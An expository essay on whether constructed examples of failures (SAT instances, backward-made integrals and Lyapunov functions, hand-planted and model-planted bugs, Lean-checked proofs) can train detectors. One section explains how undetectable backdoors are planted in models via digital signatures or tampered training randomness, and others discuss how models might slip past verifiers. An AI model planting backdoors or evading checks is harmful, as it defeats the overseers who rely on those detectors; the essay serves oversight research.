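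2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁹²⁶.

The constructor can label the list "no" and will never be wrong in practice. But the random bits no longer prove that the label is correct for this particular list, because the generator could have printed a false one. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. Since training can tolerate some wrong labels, the theorem assumes more than a constructor needs. The constructor would still have to find satisfiable lists with the same number of clauses, and planting solutions in the obvious way would again reveal the labels.

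The usual way to avoid such traces is to generate problems at random and have a solver label them. But as *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* points out, this cannot supply problems that are too hard for the solver. Gal and colleagues returned to construction and tried to make the problems resemble real ones. For a satisfiable example, they pick a hidden setting and build the clauses so that the number of entries per clause that agree with it follows the distribution in an existing benchmark. For an unsatisfiable example, they pick a few variables and include a clause for every possible pattern of them, like the four clauses on *a* and *b* above. With three variables, this takes eight clauses. They then add filler clauses that match the benchmark's statistics.

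At 250 variables, their method makes a labelled pair in about 9 milliseconds, more than 400 times faster than using CaDiCaL. They trained a neural network on 10,000 constructed examples and tested it on benchmark problems with 10 to 40 variables, half of them satisfiable. It classified 64.0 percent correctly, against 50 percent for guessing. When the constructed data hadn't been matched to the benchmark, accuracy stayed close to guessing no matter how much they used.

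The matching clearly helped, but 64 percent is low for problems that a solver finishes in about a millisecond. One possible reason is that every unsatisfiable training example contains eight clauses covering all patterns of the same three variables, which no satisfiable example can contain. A program that looked only for this group would label the training data perfectly. On the benchmark, where such a group would almost never occur by chance, it would label every problem satisfiable and score 50 percent. The network must have learned something more useful, but training on these labels did not discourage the shortcut. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that models may overfit to regularities of the generator, and that matched statistics cannot reproduce all the structure of industrial problems.

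### Correct labels that no detector can use

In the SAT examples, a detector can do well on constructed data by learning something too easy. A detector can also learn nothing from perfect labels. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it control a model's output. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

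Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time program can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the two differ. This guarantee covers only detectors that query the model without looking inside it.

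The other method is harder to defend against because it survives a full inspection of the model's weights and training data. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for models that learn from random Fourier features and for simple neural networks with a single hidden layer, but not for large networks trained in the ordinary way.

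Suppose a constructor uses this method to make 100,000 backdoored models and trains another 100,000 honestly. Every label is correct, and the constructor can produce the failure at will, but a detector trained on these models still won't work. Making the models, training the detector and running it can be combined into one polynomial-time program, and the proof shows that no such program can tell the two kinds of model apart. The constructor's privileged information is the key, which the detector can't recover from the examples.

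So being able to construct a failure doesn't guarantee that constructed labels can supervise it. How often this happens outside cryptography is unclear. Attackers more commonly plant backdoors by slipping doctored examples into the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think these backdoors probably leave traces that an inspection can find. They also suggest defences that don't need a detector. The bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. It could also add noise to each application before giving it to the model, but this works only if the bank knows a limit on how much the company's customers will change their applications.

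### Failures without a formal definition

All of these results require a precise definition of which inputs count as "yes". The question "Does some input make this program reveal the password within a minute?" is precise enough for the theorem to apply, at least if program size is unbounded, but "Is this reply subtly deceptive?" is not, because it has no agreed definition that anyone could prove NP-hard. For such failures, the theorem is not evidence for or against the claim that constructors can't produce them.

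One step of the proof does carry over informally. A constructor who is sure of a label has a record of how they made the example, and can use it to explain the label to anyone who accepts that the method works. Constructed examples therefore include only cases whose labels somebody can explain, and would leave out any error that no human could understand, even with help. Many subtle failures may still be easy to explain once someone has found them. An auditor can take months to see through a misleading financial report, then explain the problem in one sentence after learning which debt the company left out.

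A short explanation can also be very hard to find. For example, it is very hard to recover two large primes from their product alone. Constructed examples of deception therefore needn't be easy to detect. But multiplying the primes guarantees that the product has those factors, while no known procedure guarantees that a model told to deceive really intends to.

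## Can a constructor plant a flaw it could not find?

Planting a flaw may be easier than finding one, just as multiplying two primes takes far less work than recovering them from the product. Suppose a programmer changes "on or before" to "before" at line 1,140 of a payroll program, so that anyone who retires on the last day of a month loses their final payment. A reviewer has to consider every line and the many ways each could be wrong, while the programmer had to think of only one change to one line. The programmer can label the program correctly even if they would have missed the same bug in a colleague's work.

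The programmer's privileged information is the location of the change and the fact that it does harm. Making any edit is enough to know its location, but knowing that it does harm requires another source, such as a mathematical rule that guarantees the result, a failing test, or the programmer's own understanding of the code.

### Integrals made backwards

Differentiating a function, or finding its rate of change, means applying a few fixed rules. Integrating reverses this and can be very hard. One standard algorithm takes more than 100 pages to describe in full. But anyone can make a solved integration problem by starting from the answer and differentiating it. For example, the derivative of *x*² sin *x* is 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x*, so an integral of 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x* is *x*² sin *x*.

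Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, made 40 million problems this way to train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One of their examples has the answer arcsin(4*x*⁴ − 14*x*³ + *x*²), whose derivative is

(16*x*³ − 42*x*² + 2*x*) / √(1 − (4*x*⁴ − 14*x*³ + *x*²)²).

Multiplying out the square turns the expression under the root into −16*x*⁸ + 112*x*⁷ − 204*x*⁶ + 28*x*⁵ − *x*⁴ + 1. Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, failed to integrate this version but integrated the one that still showed the square. A constructor who starts from the answer knows about the square, and multiplying it out hides it from the solver. The label here is an answer rather than a verdict on a flaw, but the constructor has the same advantage over the solver as the payroll programmer has over the reviewer.

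Lample and Charton also generated problems forwards, by writing random functions and keeping the ones that SymPy, a free algebra program, could integrate. They built a third set using integration by parts, a rule that derives new integrals from known ones. They tested models on problems from each generator. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of a model's 50 candidate answers was correct.

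| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward-trained model fell from 99.7 percent to 27.5 percent because the problems were different. Its labels were all correct, since differentiation guarantees them. Backward-made problems averaged 70 symbols and their solutions 21, while forward-made problems averaged 19 symbols and their solutions 50. The model had learned that integrating makes an expression shorter. It failed on functions as simple as *x*⁵ sin *x*, which calculus students integrate by hand, because the answer is a long sum that a random generator would almost never produce. The constructor therefore rarely made such problems, although it could easily make ones that Mathematica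 could not solve.

On 500 backward-made problems, the model scored 99.6 percent and Mathematica, given 30 seconds per problem, scored 84 percent. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, objected that this test set was biased because it consisted of long expressions with much shorter integrals. He also pointed out that the derivative of a function nested three deep is a product of three factors, which a given differentiation program will probably write in the same order every time. Nobody had tested whether the model relied on that order.

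Davis also described problems that the generators would practically never make. The expression sin²(e^(e^*x*)) + cos²(e^(e^*x*)) looks hard to integrate, but it always equals 1, so its integral is *x*. Most complicated functions have no integral that can be written in ordinary functions. A small change to a backward-made problem will almost certainly produce a function like this, and the model will still give an answer, which has to be wrong. All its training problems had solutions, so it had no examples from which to learn when not to answer.

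Adding other kinds of problem to the training set repaired most of the damage, as the last row of the table shows. But *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) questions whether mixing the data fixed the overfitting or only taught the model several sets of patterns. The training and test problems were also very similar. According to *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024), all three methods produce many problems that differ only in their coefficients. A model's score of nearly 100 percent on a generator's own problems may therefore be due partly to near-copies of the test problems in the training set.

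Davis concluded that flawless synthetic labels are effectively impossible in open-world domains. That is probably true, but training doesn't need flawless labels. The mismatch between generators is a more serious problem for constructed data, because it appeared even though every label was correct.

### A problem with no general method

Backward generation might only save effort on integrals, since SymPy and Mathematica can solve many of them. But Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, applied it to a problem that nobody knows how to solve in general.

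They wanted to show that systems of equations are stable, meaning that a system that starts close to its resting point stays close. In 1892, Lyapunov proved that a system is stable if it has a certain kind of function *V*, which works rather like energy. *V* is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit far away. It also never increases as the system moves. If *f* gives the system's direction and speed at each point, and ∇*V* is the direction in which *V* rises fastest, this last condition is

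∇*V* · *f* ≤ 0.

Checking the condition for a proposed *V* is often manageable. But Lyapunov's theorem does not show how to find *V*, and more than 130 years later there is still no general method.

A constructor can choose *V* and then build a system to fit it. Take *V* = *x*² + *y*², for which ∇*V* = (2*x*, 2*y*). The simplest system that fits moves straight downhill, with *f* = (−2*x*, −2*y*). Alfarano and colleagues rejected this choice because a solver could recover *V* just by integrating, which is an easier problem. They cited the warning by Yehuda and colleagues that generators can drift towards easy sub-problems. Their solution was to scale the downhill movement by random amounts and add random sideways movement, which leaves *V* unchanged. Adding 3*xy* times the sideways direction (*y*, −*x*) to the example gives

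d*x*/d*t* = −2*x* + 3*xy*² and d*y*/d*t* = −2*y* − 3*x*²*y*.

The new terms in ∇*V* · *f*, 6*x*²*y*² and −6*x*²*y*², cancel, leaving −4*x*² − 4*y*². The label is still guaranteed, but *V* is now harder to infer from the equations.

One natural way of choosing the sideways directions divided terms by the length of ∇*V*, leaving a trace that a model could have used to work back to *V*. Alfarano and colleagues noticed this and chose the directions differently. As with planted solutions to SAT problems, such a fix protects only against traces that somebody has thought of.

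They trained a model on a million backward-made systems of polynomial equations. It solved nearly all the test systems made the same way, and 73 percent of a set made forwards. The forward set contained randomly generated systems that an existing algorithm could solve. The drop was much smaller than for integration. The model did worse on *barrier functions*, which satisfy a weaker version of the conditions on *V*, and found only 35 percent of them.

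Alfarano and colleagues then added 300 solved barrier problems to the million training examples. Accuracy rose from 35 to 89 percent on barrier functions and from 73 to 83 percent on the forward-made Lyapunov problems. The second gain is more surprising, because the extra examples came from an easier, related problem.

They also tested the models on random systems with no known answers, after removing the obviously unstable ones. For polynomial systems with up to five equations, the model found a Lyapunov function in 10.1 percent of cases, against 2.1 percent for the best existing tool. For systems with other functions, where no algorithm is known, a model trained on a wider mixture succeeded in 12.7 percent. Separate programs checked the answers. Nobody knows how many of the systems tested were stable, so these percentages don't show what share of the solvable problems the models solved.

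This is strong evidence for the reply from privileged information. The constructors had no general method for solving the problem, yet their labels trained a model that solved cases existing tools couldn't. But they had two advantages that someone planting deception in a chatbot's replies would lack: an equation that guaranteed every label, and an algorithm that solved the easy cases and supplied the 300 forward-made examples.

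### Bugs planted by hand

Whoever plants a bug in a computer program has to understand the change or test it, because no equation guarantees that the change will do harm. McAleese and colleagues relied mainly on people's understanding of the changes to train OpenAI's CriticGPT.

Paid contractors received a programming question with ChatGPT's answer and were asked to add a subtle bug to the answer. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that makes a list of *n* empty lists. ChatGPT's code created *n* separate lists. The contractor replaced it with code that repeats a single list *n* times. Printing the result shows *n* empty lists either way, but in the altered version, adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

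The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review, and tested the bug three times against a language-model critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to spot.

CriticGPT learned from rankings of critiques, not directly from labels such as "flawed at line 6". Contractors ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description of the bug. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was rewarded for critiques that this model scored highly. The contractors could check critiques against the planted bug, and they agreed with each other significantly more often about which critique was better when they had such a bug to refer to.

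McAleese and colleagues tested how well people could find the planted bugs by having contractors review code that someone else had altered. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic.

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT and CriticGPT, so people with roughly similar skills could plant bugs that others often missed. This doesn't quite show that anyone planted a bug they couldn't find themselves. McAleese and colleagues attributed the misses mainly to short reviews, then to reviewers' unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs. A more careful reviewer might have found many of the bugs. A cleaner test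 would give contractors their own altered programs a year later, once they had forgotten the changes.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural errors in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons, compared with over 80 percent on planted bugs. The natural errors all came from answers in which an earlier reviewer had pointed out a clear problem, so this test provides little evidence about natural errors that people miss.

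Another test comes closer to that question. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. Some of the difference may arise because the critic picked out answers that were worse than average, as a useful critic should, and some because contractors believed critiques that described problems that weren't there.

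Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both natural and planted errors, though GPT-4 judged this comparison instead of people. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too often about critiques of unaltered code to provide a good training signal. If so, planting errors helped mostly by making the labels more reliable, which mattered more than the realism of natural examples.

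But CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, because mentioning those errors seldom earned a better ranking.

CriticGPT also had trouble with very hard code. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code, and CriticGPT-style critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers thought this was probably because they had used far more computing power to find the solutions than the critic used to examine them. These critics date from 2024, and the researchers didn't test how much it would have helped to give them more computing power, so the result is better evidence about that generation of models than about planting flaws.

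### Difficulty by selection

McAleese and colleagues report that the planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. But they collected the natural bugs because someone had already caught them, so those bugs would look easy compared with almost any others.

Software testers had faced a similar problem two decades earlier. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared three kinds of fault. Space, a program from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults found during testing and use. In seven much smaller programs, ten people had planted a total of 132 faults that they tried to make realistic. For all eight programs, Andrews and colleagues also generated *mutants*, which are copies with one small automatic change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign turned into a minus.

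They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each program and counted how many faults each set exposed. In Space, an average set exposed 77 percent of the real faults and 75 percent of the mutants, so these automatic changes were about as hard to detect as real faults. In the other programs, the sets exposed 90 to 99 percent of the mutants but only 63 to 93 percent of the hand-planted faults. On average, a single test exposed a real fault in Space 14 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for a hand-planted fault in the other programs.

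The hand-planted faults had been filtered by difficulty, so they don't show that people naturally plant difficult faults. The team that created them discarded about 38 percent because too many tests detected them, and another 18 percent because they were too hard to detect. Andrews and colleagues take this as support for their view that the remaining faults were unrepresentative. They also had real faults from only one program, which was more than ten times as long as any of the others.

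Selection doesn't make the planted faults less useful as training data. A constructor can get difficult examples without knowing in advance which flaws will be difficult, by planting many and keeping the ones that a reviewer, a critic or a set of tests tends to miss. The rule that a critic should miss a bug at least once in three tries works the same way.

However, if no test exposes a change, the altered program may behave exactly like the original, in which case there is no flaw. Andrews and colleagues treated all such mutants as harmless, but accepted that some might not be. So the harder a planted flaw is to detect, the more its label depends on the constructor's judgement that the flaw is real.

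### Models that insert the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could be trained to do the tampering, since the models' bugs might look more like the mistakes that models make naturally. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, did something similar for mathematics, using two copies of a small language model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the "sneaky generator", learned to turn a correct step in a solution into an incorrect one. The other, the critic, learned to judge whether a step is correct. If the critic caught a planted error, it gained a point and the generator lost one. If the critic missed the error, it lost a point and the generator gained one.

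Without a check, the generator could win the game by making harmless changes, so Chen and colleagues tested every change. They had a language model complete the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered step. They kept a change only if at least 75 percent of completions from the original step reached the right answer and none of those from the altered step did. The constructor therefore doesn't need to understand a flaw, because the completions provide evidence that it does harm. However, the test rejects any error from which the model can recover, and it works only on problems that the model can usually solve.

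At the start, 21.5 percent of the generator's changes derailed the solver, and the critic missed 20.6 percent of those, so about 4 in 100 attempts succeeded. That yield is low, but a program can repeat the attempt any number of times, and training raised both rates. This comes closer than the CriticGPT study to showing that a constructor can plant flaws it would miss, because the generator and critic began as copies of the same model. But they had different training before the game, so the comparison still isn't exact.

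After two rounds, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 77.7 percent on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solution steps that people had marked as right or wrong. The critic had learned from human-labelled steps before the game began, so planted errors can explain only the gain during the game.

The gain depended on keeping the generator and critic evenly matched. After the first round, the generator could fool the improved critic only 13.2 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained the critic on games between these two, its accuracy fell from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. Matching the generator against the older critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time, instead raised accuracy to 77.7 percent. A constructor can therefore be useful even if it is weaker than the detector, as long as the gap is not too large. Once the detector catches almost every flaw the constructor can plant,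 training on more of them may not help, and may even make the detector worse.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a comparable contest over software security. One model writes a patch that hides a weakness in a copy of a real application, and the other reviews the patch and has to identify where the weakness enters and where it takes effect. A location in the code can be used only after an attack on the running program has worked, so the label doesn't depend on the first model's account of what it did.

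*Peer Pressure* found that a single pair of attacker and reviewer models settles on one strategy, after which neither learns any more. The reviewer's reward keeps rising even when the attacker has stopped improving, so the problem can't be detected from the reward. The attacker still plants weaknesses that work, and the labels are still right, but the examples are all variations on one strategy. The project therefore trains populations of attackers and reviewers instead of one pair.

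### Harder flaws of familiar kinds

Constructors can make a known flaw harder to find without having a new idea about what can go wrong. They can move the shared-list bug from a three-line function to a 10,000-line program, or disguise a square by multiplying it out. They can also plant 100 flaws and keep the five that a critic misses.

To plant a new kind of flaw, a constructor must first think of it, or else produce it by accident. Chen and colleagues had their generator choose from five predefined types of error. The weaknesses in *Peer Pressure* belong to classes that security researchers already knew. CriticGPT's contractors could choose freely, but they chose some types of bug much more often than others, and the critic tended to miss the types they seldom chose. A constructor with privileged information knows where a flaw is, but only after thinking of the flaw, which is why the vault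 operator couldn't plant the transistor attack.

Blind changes are a partial exception, because deleting statements from a program at random could cause a failure that nobody had imagined. The backward-made Lyapunov problems also came from random choices, and their constructors had never seen most of the functions involved. But this works because an equation or a test can establish the label without anyone understanding the example. The kinds of changes available also limit the range of flaws. Deleting one statement can remove a security check, but it is unlikely to turn a program into a convincing solution to the wrong problem.

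A highly capable model could extend the range further. Where a test can confirm the damage, for example by successfully attacking a running program, people could use the model's labels without having to trust the model.

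## Can failures nobody can produce on demand be sampled and checked instead?

If a test can confirm that a flaw does harm, a team may not need to plant the flaw and could instead sample a model's ordinary work. A million programs might contain kinds of bugs that no constructor has imagined, and the team could collect any that a person or a checker recognised, without knowing what causes them.

People who favour sampling and checking usually cite the *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a system produces outputs with some property and how well it recognises them. If recognising is easier, checked samples could include failures that constructors can't produce on demand. But these labels come from judging finished outputs, so they include the checker's mistakes.

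### Rare failures and false alarms

A checker's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Let *p* be the share of outputs that contain the failure, *t* the share of those that the checker flags, and *f* the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged outputs that really contain the failure is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1 percent contain the failure, and the checker flags 80 percent of the failures and 5 percent of the sound outputs. It then flags 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs, so only about 14 percent of the flagged outputs are real failures. If it flagged only 0.1 percent of the sound outputs, there would be about 10 false alarms, and about 89 percent of the flagged outputs would be real failures.

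Most flags are correct only if *f* is below *pt*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.8 percent here. If only 1 output in 10,000 contained the failure, the limit would be about 0.008 percent. Checking the flagged outputs again helps if the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. At the original rates, such a check would leave 64 failures and about 25 false alarms. It would help much less if the same features misled both checks.

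Only 20 of the 9,425 outputs that pass contain the failure, but those 20 may not be typical failures. If 80 of the original failures were crude and 20 were subtle, a checker that caught every crude one and no subtle one would also have a *t* of 80 percent. A detector trained on its labels would learn to treat subtle failures as sound, as it would if trained on constructed sets with hidden flaws.

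### Bugs that nobody asked for

Software is a natural place to try sampling, because most large projects already have tests. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 work as a coding agent on 128 projects. They asked it to introduce a subtle bug in some runs, and in others to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. Either way, they recorded a bug if any of the project's existing tests then failed.

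They measured how often three models repaired these bugs and those in two older collections, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. SWE-smith's bugs come mostly from small changes to existing code, and R2E-Gym's come from undoing changes that programmers had made. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired.

| Source of bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-smith | 65.9 | 77.5 | 29.4 |
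| R2E-Gym | 63.5 | 68.7 | 32.8 |
| Planted on request | 54.6 | 67.8 | 13.4 |
| Accidental | 41.4 | 53.4 | 18.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had made both the requested and the accidental bugs, and it failed to repair most of the accidental ones. GPT-5 also did worst on the accidental bugs, but GPT-4o did worst on the requested ones, so accidental bugs aren't harder for every model. Size may explain part of the difference. The feature additions averaged about 207 lines of code, compared with about 15 for the requested bugs, so they left much more new code to search.

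When a language model sorted all the bugs by type, the accidental ones were also spread more evenly across types and looked more like those in human-written code. Most of the requested bugs involved stale records or data that two parts of a program shared by mistake. But the prompt requesting them had suggested several faults of this sort, so a different prompt might have produced a wider range.

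Sonwane and colleagues report that training on the accidental bugs gave results 2 percent better with about half the data. They compare 1,200 bugs with 3,000 in one place and with 2,300 in another, so it is unclear how much less data they used. Their comparison with equal amounts of data is easier to interpret. They took a 32-billion-parameter model they had already trained on 5,621 successful repairs and trained it further on 1,200 repairs from one source at a time. Before this extra training, the model scored 49.9 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. It scored 51.9 percent after training on accidental bugs, 49.9 percent after training on requested ones, and 50.5 and 50.7 percent after training on the older collections.

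The advantage over requested bugs is therefore about 10 problems in 500, and the advantage over the older collections is smaller. The same training slightly lowered the score of a model with 14 billion parameters, from 41.1 to 40.4 percent, although reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs raised it to 42.2. The results are modest evidence that accidental failures make better training material, but because these models were learning to repair bugs, the results are not evidence that training on accidental failures produces better detectors.

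The tests sometimes flagged changes that did no harm. In one project, the agent added a new category to a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because it checked for the old list of categories. In another, a test failed with a message congratulating the programmer on improving the colour contrast. Both changes did fail a test, but it is doubtful that either should be labelled a bug. Sonwane and colleagues don't report how common such cases were.

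They do expect the supply of accidental bugs to shrink as models get better at adding features, and they suggest having the weaker model in training make the bugs instead. This would keep up the supply, but a detector for a strong model's mistakes may need different examples from those a weaker model produces.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Whether tests are a lucky exception depends on how often checking is easier than producing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, applies the idea to oversight in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People often miss subtle bugs in a large program, but can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real once a model points to it.

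In the formula, the model's suggestions raise *t* and the person's judgement keeps *f* low. But the model must already be able to find this kind of bug, which the labels were supposed to teach. A weak critic could still start the process and improve over several rounds, as long as it sometimes points to bugs that people miss.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the intuition comes from problems in NP, and that outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. To prove that a contractor's code has no security holes, a client first has to define precisely what the code should do, which can take as much work as writing it.

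Paul Christiano has replied that a buyer doesn't need to be able to check every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one whose halting depends on an unsolved problem and ask for another. This is a good answer for a buyer of working programs, but it is less helpful to someone collecting failures, because if they throw out every unclear case, they keep only the failures that are easy to recognise.

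Even if checking work is easier than producing it, checking can still be difficult. Refereeing a 40-page proof takes less effort than writing it, but referees still miss errors. The quality of the labels depends on *t* and *f*, and a checker can do badly on both.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a verifier can also generate, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. The two abilities then differ only in how much search they require. Likewise, if a checker can recognise a failure, a constructor could eventually produce it by sampling, provided that the model makes it at all. For such failures, the premise that constructors "cannot produce" them is a claim about how much sampling they would need. It is still a claim about ability when the checker can't recognise the failure.

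### What language models can recognise

Language models could serve as checkers where no exact test exists, though recent measurements of how well this works are mixed. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with expert graders on solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and found that even the best model left considerable room for improvement. The paper's own grading method reduced error by 14 percent relative to the best earlier method. A grader that is usually right about a single step can still misjudge a long proof, because every claim in the proof needs checking.

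Those tests had a marking standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines models that must write the standard themselves by listing every answer a marker should accept. The models leave out valid answers without any sign that the list is incomplete. A checker built from such a list would reject the valid answers missing from it, and each rejection would enter the training data as a false failure.

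Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) report the most controlled measurement in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. They regularly asked each model to supply the answer and to judge whether a given answer was right. The models consistently learned to recognise correct answers before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

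Davidson and colleagues gave equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Without such weighting, a checker that approves everything looks accurate whenever errors are rare. If 10 percent of claims are false, that checker is right 90 percent of the time.

The researchers then replaced some facts with new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to judge answers, they often confirmed both the new one and the old one. Checkers like these would miss outdated answers even if they did well on average. The researchers also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to very different extents. The models could neither recognise nor recall answers with too little coverage, could recognise them with more, and could do both with still more. The gap between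 recognising and recalling therefore exists only in a middle range of coverage, and a fact that training hardly covered is as hard to check as to produce.

These results are empirical. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a gap between judging and writing answers is possible in principle for a verifier that scores answers using a language model's own probabilities. Such a verifier can rank every right answer above every wrong one while the model's chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that starts at one in a billion can remain tiny. A detector therefore doesn't need to be able to produce good work to judge it, but the proof doesn't show where the detector's training labels would come from.

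### Proofs that a computer checks

Sampling and checking works best in formal mathematics, where a mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean and a computer can check every step. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that an ideal verifier has to be accurate, cheap to run, and reliable even when a model is trained to get past it. By its account, only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet all three conditions today. Human raters and language-model judges become unreliable if a model trains against them for long enough.

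During 2026, models began to produce such proofs for problems that nobody had solved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof by Harmonic's system Aristotle that settled a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A search found no earlier solution. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two other systems each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate contest. *LeanMarathon* (2026) converted seven theorems from two AI-assisted research papers into Lean, along with the intermediate results they needed, for a total of 258 proofs.

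Sampling attempts and checking them provides examples that are known to be good, which constructors find hardest to make. Someone can sample a thousand attempts at a theorem and keep any that Lean accepts, without understanding any of them. Rejection is much weaker evidence that an attempt is flawed, because Lean may reject a sound argument that is incomplete or badly translated. If someone proves in Lean that an argument's conclusion is false, the argument must contain an error, though Lean doesn't show where.

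Lean can accept a file that doesn't contain a real proof. It lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add new axioms, so a model could assume what it was meant to prove. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) therefore accepts a file only if it builds, contains every required theorem, and has no "sorry", new axioms or similar tricks.

Even then, Lean checks only the theorem as written in Lean. *AIProver* (2026) warns that code can pass while proving a different theorem from the paper's, or while silently repairing a flawed step. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which may be quick for a contest problem but takes much more work for a theory with many new definitions.

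Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a repaired step can produce a false label. They wrote a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 when the right value is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. The model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who used Lean's verdict to label the original proof would have wrongly labelled it "sound".

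The usual procedure makes this likely, because a model revises the Lean version until it passes and nothing compares the result with the original. If the original contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it. A faithful translation also requires resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose, which Bastounis and colleagues prove is in general harder than deciding whether a program halts. That is a worst-case result, and people can still compare particular passages by hand, but this is slow and needs experts.

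Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version. The proof is meant to show that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one place, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5 and so is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the Lean result is good evidence for the label "this theorem is true", but not for "this written proof is correct", which is the label that a detector that reads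 written proofs needs.

Many written proofs have no Lean version. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

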